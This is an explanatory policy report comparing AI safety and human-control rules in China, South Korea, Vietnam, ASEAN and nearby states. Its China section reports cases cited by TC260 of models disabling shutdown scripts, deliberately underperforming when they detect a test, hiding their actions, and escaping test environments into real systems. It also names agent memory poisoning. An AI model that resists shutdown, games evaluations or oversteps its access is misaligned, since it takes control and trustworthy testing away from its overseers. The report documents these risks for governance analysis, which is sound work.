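# AI safety and controllability rules in East and Southeast Asia: where they agree and where they differ

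## What safety and controllability mean in these documents

Governments in East and Southeast Asia have written laws, technical standards and voluntary guides to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and under human control. South Korea and Vietnam have comprehensive AI laws in force, and Japan has a law that mainly promotes AI. China combines binding rules on online services with non-binding guidance on wider risks. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, and Malaysia uses voluntary guidelines while it prepares a law. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) publishes guides for its member states and companies operating there.

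Safety, at its simplest, means that an AI system does not harm people through malfunction or misuse. Controllability is the extent to which people can direct, limit, correct and stop the system. Officials often treat both as points of agreement. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* notes that the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, from a 2024 conference, puts controllability next to safety, reliability and fairness. But drafters mean several things by control, so two governments can endorse the same sentence with quite different duties in mind.

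### Four senses of control

Control in the narrowest sense concerns who has the last word on a single decision. For example, a loan officer sees a credit score from an AI system and decides whether to lend, or a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis and decides whether to accept it. Vietnam's legislators made it a general principle of their AI law that AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility" (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, the government news portal's English translation).

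Control can also mean the power to stop or override a system while it runs. ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* recommends precautions that let people intervene when a system makes an unsafe decision, or that let the system disengage itself safely. For example, the driver of an autonomous car should be able to take back control easily. A person can have this power without making the final decision in each case. Nobody can approve each order that a high-speed trading program places, but someone can switch the program off. Conversely, the loan officer can reject any one recommendation but may have no way to withdraw a faulty scoring model from the bank's other branches.

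Loss of control, a worry about the most advanced models in particular, means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document hosted by the AI evaluator METR, lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. In China, technical experts put loss of control first among their principles for trustworthy AI in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document of September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that they proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker is a stronger stop button, and it helps only if the system cannot work around it. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory,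 described the core objective as having moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

This became a practical concern for governments in 2026 because AI agents (systems that plan and act with limited human input) entered the real computer systems of outside organisations during tests by their developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged such cases.

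Finally, control can mean state control over the content that AI systems produce or over who supplies the technology. Sheehan and Singer observe that politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs playing a smaller part. Control over supply is about dependence on foreign chips, models and networks, which concerns other countries as well as China. In Vietnam, important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister puts them on a list. The purpose, in VGP's translation, is to ensure "safety, security, and control capabilities".

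None of the four implies another. For example, a hospital can give its doctors the final say on every output of a foreign model that runs on foreign servers. A regulator can license a domestic chatbot that avoids every forbidden topic but has never been tested for resistance to shutdown. Each time the word appears, anyone comparing the region's rules has to check who is supposed to control what.

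### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese texts add a translation problem because the word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, or protection from accidental harm, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have to choose between the two each time. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), their translation of China's national standard for generative AI services, they mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, although the standard's own English title uses "security". ASEAN's guide, written in English, uses "safety" for finding and reducing risks to the people who build and use a system, and "security" for defence against attacks such as the poisoning of training data.

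A draft Chinese standard on data annotation, the work of labelling examples for a model to learn from, uses *anquan* even more broadly. The term covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and, according to the draft's translators in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's view are therefore "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair objection to the content rules, but it applies much less to a clause about emergency shutdown, which could appear in almost any country's guidance. Chinese safety documents contain both kinds of clause, often close together, so a reader has to judge each one separately.

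By 2013, the Chinese phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) had been in use for at least five years and applied to networks, hardware and software. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year sharpened Chinese fears of depending on American equipment. In September 2014, rules for bank technology attached concrete requirements to the phrase, as The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) recounts. Certain products had to be based on domestic intellectual property, come through a "controllable" supply chain and use encryption that the government had certified. Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015 and China soon suspended them, but the phrase reappeared in draft insurance rules that October. Leaders at China's industry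 ministry concluded more broadly that foreign networks tend not to be controllable and that China must build "independent and controllable" ones, according to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021).

In newer official usage, the phrase leans towards human control of AI but keeps its older meaning. When Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that AI development must remain safe and controllable, he was calling for stronger oversight to keep the technology under human control. He also called for self-reliance in the same speech, as the title of Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* shows.

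### Who has the duties, and how closely a person watches

AI rules divide duties among developers, providers and deployers. A developer designs, builds or trains a system. A provider puts it on the market or into use under its own name or brand, whoever built it. A deployer uses it in its work. For example, a laboratory that trains a model to read X-rays is a developer, a software company that sells the model under its own brand is a provider, and a hospital that runs it on patients' scans is a deployer. A single company can hold all three roles.

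These definitions follow Vietnam's law. ASEAN's guide defines only developers, deployers and users, so it has no separate category for a company that just rebrands someone else's system. Vietnam's law requires such a company to classify the system's risk before anyone uses it.

ASEAN uses three terms for a person's role in an AI system's decisions. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and the person decides, as when a navigation app suggests a turn and the driver chooses whether to follow it. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene, as when a car steers itself but the driver keeps her hands on the wheel. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions alone, like a driverless car whose passengers have no controls.

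It is safer to read "human-out-of-the-loop" as meaning that nobody takes part in individual decisions, and to treat the power to stop the system as a separate matter. ASEAN describes the arrangement as one with no option of human override, but its example is an online service's recommendation algorithm, which the company running it can presumably switch off. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee much by itself either. ASEAN warns of automation bias, in which a reviewer grows so used to a system being right that she approves its recommendations out of habit and misses the occasional error. To judge a recommendation properly, the reviewer needs time and some understanding of what it is based on.

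### Kinds of instrument, from statute to declaration

The documents also differ in legal force. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a statute. Its English name varies. CSET's translation is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), though "Basic" would be more literal than "Framework".

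A decree is issued by the government to fill in what the statute leaves open. It is also binding, within the limits the statute sets. South Korea's act and its Enforcement Decree took effect together on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Vietnam's legislators left a great deal to later rules. For instance, the article on risk levels requires the government to elaborate on it, and the prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems, so the statute alone does not settle which systems fall into the strictest category.

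A technical standard sets out in detail how to meet a requirement, and its force depends on how regulators use it. The European Commission describes European standards as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", because companies use them to learn what to do and authorities use them to learn what to check. China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards. In early 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was drafting one mandatory and six recommended standards on AI security, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The generative AI standard mentioned above is recommended, but it supports the filing and registration of services, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. CSET still doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

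Voluntary frameworks have less force than standards. In these, an agency or expert body recommends good practice without penalties for ignoring it. A regional guide does the same for several countries at once, and ASEAN states that its guide does not supersede any existing or upcoming law. A leaders' declaration has the least force, since it records the shared aims of heads of government and places no duties on companies.

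This ranking is by legal form, and a document's place in it can rise. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Only four months after the first version of China's AI safety framework appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

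### The EU AI Act as a reference point

Several Asian laws borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Act bans unacceptable-risk uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending, must meet strict requirements, including risk assessment, activity logs and human oversight. Limited-risk uses, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure duties, while minimal-risk uses have none; Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives spam filters and video games as examples of minimal risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but its high-risk duties have not yet begun. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according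 to the European Commission. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025. A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

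Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call the Vietnamese statute a clear example of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, places the Korean statute in the same international move towards risk-based regulation. Both statutes differ from the EU law. Vietnam has three risk levels and deals with prohibited acts in a separate article. South Korea uses the term "high-impact" where Vietnam and the EU use "high-risk", and it adds safety duties for high-performance AI, its category for the most capable models. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called those duties a world first. That claim needs qualifying, because EU duties to assess and reduce systemic risks from general-purpose models already applied. Both Asian statutes took effect in early 2026, well over a year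 before the EU's requirements for high-risk uses are due to apply.

### The main instruments

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Voluntary; separate binding rules cover generative AI services and content |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Enacted January 2025, in force 22 January 2026 | Binding statute, with a decree |
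| Japan | AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Statute without penalties; voluntary guidelines alongside it |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework | Second edition 2020, with later additions | Voluntary |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Enacted December 2025, in force 1 March 2026 | Binding statute, with details left to decrees |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics | 2024 | Voluntary; a law is in preparation |
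| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | 2024 | Voluntary regional guide |

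## China: the AI Safety Governance Framework and the rules around it

China's fullest account of AI safety and human control is TC260's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September 2026. It follows version 1.0 of September 2024 and version 2.0 of September 2025. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, prepared all three under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies worked on the latest version, according to the state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

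Penalties for AI companies come from other rules, most of which deal with online services and the content they produce.

### What is new in version 3.0

TC260 begins the preface by observing that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It adds that cyberattacks have become easier to automate and that failures in computer networks increasingly have physical effects. It also describes a self-accelerating trend in which models learn and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, gave a similar warning about self-improving AI at the 2025 World AI Conference, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

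The list of risks includes models that behave in ways nobody intended. To finish a task, such a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing it or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

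TC260 concludes that this behaviour makes AI systems harder to operate and interrupt and casts doubt on safety tests. A model that can detect an evaluation may pass an inspection and then behave differently in use. This is awkward for the framework, which relies on testing nearly everywhere.

The framework now covers agents under their own heading, with four groups of risk. An agent may hold more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. The agent may misread its instructions or drift from its goal while planning. The tools it calls may be compromised. Its memory may be too, and false information planted there can distort later decisions. TC260 also describes agents that start a cyberattack unprompted in pursuit of a legitimate goal. Robots and other machines with AI have a separate heading, which covers injuries, emotional manipulation and faults that spread from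 one machine to a whole fleet. The longest of the three appendices is a risk management framework for agents.

The older Chinese concerns about control remain in the same chapter. TC260 lists the risk that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Its data risks include training material that leads a model to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content. It also criticizes both closed and open-source releases. The maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Anyone can remove the safety mechanisms from an open-source model, and its maker cannot fix every copy.

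### The principles, and how they pull against each other

Version 3.0 has five governance principles. TC260 added the fifth, "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", in version 2.0. The current wording singles out agents that act outside human control as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

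An appendix on trustworthy AI, also new in version 2.0, made the idea more specific. It calls for a human control system "at critical stages" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer), under which people keep the final decision. A company could do this in quite different ways, such as having an employee approve each payment an agent makes, or having the employee set a spending limit once and watch the account. Circuit breakers are a further safeguard that works after a decision has gone wrong.

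In the first principle, TC260 wants regulators to be tolerant of new technology and to use sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company's mistakes have limited consequences. The introduction to the principles calls promoting AI innovation the top priority. But the first principle also says the authorities should act promptly against risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. TC260 does not explain how to choose between tolerance and prompt action when a promising product carries a small chance of serious harm.

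The other three principles are less contentious. They cover grading by risk, combining technical measures with management, and international cooperation, including a role for China's proposed world AI cooperation body.

### How the framework grew from 2024 to 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework already included the possibility that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted in the week of the framework's release. Version 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, such as a biased algorithm or poisoned training data, and application risks, which come from its use or misuse.

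Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects such as lost jobs, energy use and damage to education (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* sets out the differences). China's computer emergency response centre and TC260 released it jointly, and the acknowledgements included Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. The drafters addressed the dangers of open-source models for the first time, since defects in these models can pass to every product built on them. They also warned that terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the change of method as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life.

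The 2025 edition also introduced a way to grade risks, which version 3.0 keeps in outline. It assigns one of five levels based on three factors: the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. SESEC translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people would presumably be graded low. An agent that dispatches ambulances for a province would score high on setting and probably on the other two factors.

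The scheme has no formula for combining the factors. Sheehan and Singer call it high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and it is meant for each industry's regulators to adapt. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Until that standard exists, two regulators could reasonably give the same system different grades.

### What developers, providers and users should do

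TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) addressed each group separately. Service providers were to publish what their products can and cannot do. Users in key sectors, such as government departments, were to avoid relying on AI alone for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The advice about switching is more practical than a general call for oversight, because a hospital that has let its manual procedures lapse cannot safely switch off its scheduling system, whatever its contract with the supplier says.

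Since version 2.0, the framework has arranged its guidelines by stage of a system's life. The four stages in version 3.0 are research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. Developers do most of the work in the first stage, while providers and deployers share the work in the middle two. An organisation has to work out for itself which stages it is responsible for, which is easier for a company that does everything than for a small firm that adapts someone else's open model.

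The countermeasures vary considerably in precision. Under version 2.0, developers should exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training data, and someone can at least check whether they have. For flaws inherited from open-source models, the drafters recommended only that assessment "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer find this wording unsatisfying, and it is hard to see what a company would do differently because of it.

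Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies has described three layers of checking for version 3.0: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and make spot checks (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026, on the national radio website 央广网). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said that routine professional tests were still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The workload is also large, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

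### Which rules bind

The framework is voluntary, but regulators can still use it when they judge a company. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products, and says companies can win users' trust by following it. Regulators would probably be less forgiving of a company that ignored the framework and then had an accident, but they could fine it only if it had broken some other rule.

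| Instrument | Date | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Binding | Content, training data, security assessment and filing for public services |
| Labelling Measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | In force September 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect November 2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | Tests of training data and model answers |
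| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force January 2026 | Binding statute | State support for AI and supervision of its risks |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Government policy | Development and safe use of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | Risks, grading and countermeasures |

The generative AI measures affect companies most directly. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal systems that the public cannot use. Providers must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and personal information, and prevent content that the state prohibits. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

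A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before launch. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. The provincial office examines the file and passes it to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model already on file usually needs only a simpler registration.

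The standard behind these tests is GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET has translated. It builds on a technical document that TC260 issued in 2024. Under that document, a provider reviewing answers by hand had to sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a second set. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a provider could not pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

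The 2024 document listed 31 safety risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. None concerns a model that resists shutdown. A company preparing a chatbot for launch therefore had detailed targets for the chatbot's output but no comparable target for whether staff could stop it.

Since 1 January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI, under which the state supports research, computing infrastructure and training data, and improves ethical rules and risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets the article mainly as a policy signal and finds no new binding obligations for AI developers. The government has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law. Concordia AI also describes a voluntary TC260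 guide from September 2025 for classifying and responding to AI security incidents.

### One requirement, from recommendation to duty

Guidance on labelling AI output quickly became enforceable. In version 1.0 of the framework, published on 9 September 2024, TC260 recommended standards and regulations for explicit and implicit labels. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text on a picture. An implicit label is data inside the file that records the file's origin.

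The CAC published draft labelling rules within days. TC260 followed with a draft plan of standards in January 2025. In March, the CAC and three other agencies issued the final Measures, together with a mandatory national standard on how to make the labels, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the recommendation.

The labeling duty now applies to more than the companies that make models. Providers must add the labels, and social media platforms must check uploaded files for the implicit ones. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. Authorities punish violations under existing laws.

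Labelling moved fast only partly because of the framework. The regulator, the CAC, already wanted it, and companies already knew how to do it. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers techniques such as face-swapping, had required labels since January 2023, and the CAC evidently had its draft nearly ready when version 1.0 of the framework appeared.

Circuit breakers are at a much earlier stage. Of the four main standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the labelling standard is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a report on threats from agents that includes "system intervention mechanisms" among its measures. The report also proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority for the next one to two years, starting with a basic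 security framework for agents. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards on various subjects in May 2026. A stop function would also be harder to require than a label, because an inspector can see whether a picture has a label but has to provoke a dangerous situation to learn whether a stop button works against a model that resists it.

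### Rules for agents and human-like chatbots

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the Opinions treat agents as future digital infrastructure and balance their development with governance. Opinions of this kind set a direction for government bodies and industry, and usually need further rules before anyone can enforce them. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes keeping decisions with the user as a central aim of the government's work on agents.

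Industry guidance is more concrete. In June 2026 Xinhua's online arm and a state telecommunications research academy published a guide to assistant agents that sets five security levels, L1 to L5. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that the guide covers each step of an agent's operation, from the input it receives to the tools it uses and the actions it takes. The agent should run in an isolated environment with the fewest permissions it needs, and a person should review high-risk operations. In finance, every operation that involves funds needs human review and a full record. In medicine, the agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor.

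The guide, which is voluntary, calls for a human in the loop and is strict about this where money is involved. A bank whose agent sorts invoices could follow it easily, but one whose agent makes thousands of small payments an hour would need a large staff or a different product. The guide also covers ideological review of content in government services.

With human-like chatbots, the user may be the one who loses control. The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm. In 2026 Concordia AI reported a ban on AI partners for minors. These rules deal with present harms to individuals, and they define clearly when a human must intervene, which the framework's reference to "critical stages"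 does not.

TC260 added voluntary ethics-safety guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, the guidelines create no new rules and are meant to help smaller companies in particular.

### The signals of November 2026

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The legislation is to cover resources such as data and computing power as well as key uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) links the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, and notes that the reports gave no timetable. Legal scholars had already begun drafting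 their own versions of an AI law, as Concordia AI reported in October. The announcement does not make clear whether the government will pass a single law or keep amending existing ones.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It argued that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in machine intelligence might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Party officials learn from *Qiushi* which ideas are acceptable, and sometimes which are expected. The essay doesn't bind companies, but an official who proposes a rule on loss of control can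 now cite it.

### How much the framework reveals about Chinese priorities

Some analysts see real official concern in these documents. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that one of the most important changes in version 2.0 was to bring existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer think the technical detail may mean that Beijing is "giving real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic rhetoric. They also judge that the main audience is domestic rather than foreign. The CAC's cybersecurity week is for Chinese agencies and companies, and China took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week.

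Later evidence also suggests that China takes these risks seriously. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed safety benchmark has begun to test models for deception and loss of control. Version 3.0 of the framework describes specific cases of models refusing shutdown, though a document written for show could have used only general language.

Sceptics point first to the framework's lack of legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 2.0 as a toolbox rather than hard law, and says yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence. The filing tests support this view, since a service must meet numerical targets on content before launch. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a think tank with state ties accepted the risk of loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low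 priority for governance. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

On a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow development as "fearmongering", and that state media called them a "Cold War playbook". Rejecting a slowdown suggests that China will look for safety measures that don't slow development. It doesn't prove that China is indifferent to the risk, because a government that believes in standards and testing can think a pause unnecessary.

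The sceptics are right about current enforcement. A chatbot company in China faces far more regulatory risk from a forbidden answer than from a weak shutdown control. But the evidence that officials do worry about losing control of AI has become hard to dismiss, since the regulator's own standards committee, TC260, has described models that disable their shutdown scripts. The next test is whether TC260's agent standards stay voluntary or become part of the filing process. If they become part of it, a provider would have to show that its staff can interrupt a running system before it could offer that system to the public.

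## South Korea: the AI Basic Act

South Korea requires human oversight of certain AI systems by law, while China still mostly leaves it to guidance. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its longest chapter promotes the AI industry by supporting research, training data, data centres and start-ups. The duties of companies take up only six articles, 31 to 36, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (KLRI, 2026).

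These articles create three tracks, which can overlap. For example, a company that develops generative AI and also offers loan screening has duties under both the transparency and high-impact tracks, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act and the final decree. Eichen points out that a system can also be both high-impact and high-performance.

| Track | Articles | What brings a system in | Main duties |
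|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | A product or service uses generative or high-impact AI | Advance notice; labels on generated output |
| High-impact AI | 33–35 | Use in a listed field, with a serious effect on life, safety or rights | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records |
| High-performance AI | 32 | At least 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, and two further conditions | Risk reduction over the life cycle, incident response, reports to the ministry |

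The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act and has filled in its details in three layers. The Enforcement Decree comes directly under the Act, followed by the ministry's notices and then its non-binding guidelines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry published drafts of all three in September 2025. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the ministry later said it would keep the decree largely as drafted.

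### Who has the duties

The duties apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that develop and supply AI and companies that build a product or service on someone else's AI. Foreign companies have the same duties if they serve users in South Korea. A "user", who only receives the product or service, has no such duties.

The law firm Cooley warns that the two kinds of operator do not correspond to the EU's providers and deployers. If a software company builds a diagnostic tool on another firm's model and sells it to a hospital, the software company is an operator. The hospital might be a user, because it receives the tool, or an operator, because it offers care that relies on it. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to define users as the people who ultimately receive the service.

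### Notices and labels

Operators must tell people that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI before they use it. A notice on the screen or a line in the contract, manual or terms of service is enough. Operators of generative AI must also label its output.

Labelling rules are stricter for output that leaves the service. A chatbot need only display a logo in its own window, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Output that people can download or share needs a label they can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark together with a text or voice message. Deepfakes always need a label that people can clearly recognise. An AI-drawn online comic can carry an invisible watermark. The duties do not apply where the use of AI is obvious, or where a company uses the system only for its own internal business.

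This track affects far more companies than the other two because it covers almost any public chatbot. But it does little for controllability. A label telling customers that they are talking to a machine helps them decide how far to trust it, but gives them no way to correct or stop it.

### Which systems are high-impact

Article 33 requires operators to check before launch whether their system is high-impact. The ministry's draft guideline used a two-step test, which Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) sets out. First, the operator asks whether people will use the system in one of the ten fields listed in the Act:

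- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- public services
- the assessment of school pupils

The government can add fields by decree.

In the second step, the operator judges how serious the effect could be by considering which rights are at stake, how likely and severe the harm is, and how much the system adds to existing risks. A program that predicts when a bus needs new tyres operates in a listed field, but it would probably not be serious enough to count as high-impact. Digital Today reports that the government does consider vehicles at Level 4 or above, meaning fully autonomous ones, to be high-impact.

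An operator in doubt can ask the ministry to decide, and an expert committee may advise the ministry. The courts make the final decision in a dispute.

The ministry also does not count a system as high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision, because it regards such a system as controllable. For example, a bank's model that automatically rejects loan applications is high-impact, but it may no longer be if a loan officer makes the final decision. This exception gives banks a reason to keep a human in the loop, but it also risks automation bias, since a bank could give one reviewer hundreds of recommendations a day to approve. The exception makes sense only if the ministry asks what the reviewer actually does.

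### The duties for high-impact AI

Article 34 lists the measures that an operator of high-impact AI must take. The ministry's guideline on operators' responsibilities explains them with forms and examples.

Risk management comes first. The operator writes a policy, puts someone in charge, and then identifies, assesses and reduces risks from the system's design until its retirement. One example in the guideline is a diagnostic system that might miss a disease. The developer checks whether the training data contain enough rare cases, compares the system's sensitivity with that of human experts, and makes the system withhold a diagnosis when its uncertainty is too high.

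In the guideline's sample form, a risk's score is the sum of its severity and likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. A total of 9 or 10 is critical, and 5 or 6 is low. A fault that could kill a patient (5) but almost never occurs (1) therefore counts as low, the same as a moderate fault (3) that happens now and then (3). The form is optional, and a medical device maker would be wise to use a different formula.

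The operator must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and give an overview of its training data, as far as this is technically possible. User protection covers lawful data collection, secure design and testing before launch, and monitoring, feedback and respect for users' rights after it. The guideline recommends that people be able to object to a decision. For example, a human expert could review a rejected application.

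The ministry's notice has a separate article on human oversight. During development, the operator must set criteria for when people intervene and give them a way to immediately stop the system or change its operation, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is running, the operator must regularly inspect it for errors and declining performance, and provide training on what it can and cannot do. One of the guideline's examples of when to intervene is a financial transaction of one billion won or more, which a person checks and approves first. The operator doesn't need someone to watch the system around the clock and can assign oversight to existing staff, as long as they have clear authority to step in at once.

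The notice is much more specific than the Chinese framework's call for human control "at critical stages". The Act itself requires human management and supervision, but it says only that the minister may recommend that operators comply with the details in the notice. An operator without an emergency stop could therefore argue that it supervises the system in some other way.

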